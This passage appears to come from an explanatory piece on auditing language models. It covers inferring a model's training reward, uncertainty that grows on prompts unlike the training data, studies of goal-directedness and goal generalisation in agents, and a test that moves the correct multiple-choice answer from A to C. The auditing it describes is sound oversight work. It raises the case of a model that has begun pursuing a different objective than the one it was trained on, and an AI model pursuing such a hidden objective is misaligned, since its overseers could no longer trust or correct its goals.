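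An observer who wants to recover the training reward should therefore use prompts like those in training, where the formula's assumptions are most likely to hold. If she wants to know what the model does on other kinds of prompts, she has to test it on them. *The Alignment Auditor* gives estimates whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so an auditor can see that her estimate is unreliable on unfamiliar text. This growth follows almost automatically from using a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights, and she can't use it to determine whether the model has started to pursue a different objective.

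*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) questions whether the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning hold for agents built on language models, and examines their internal representations as well as their behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to seek one object, or one and then another, and then places them in an environment with two objects. The researchers record which object each agent chooses and try to predict the choice from its training history. An auditor can run a similar test on a language model by moving the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from A to C, but she must first think of the possibility that the answer's position might affect the model's choice.
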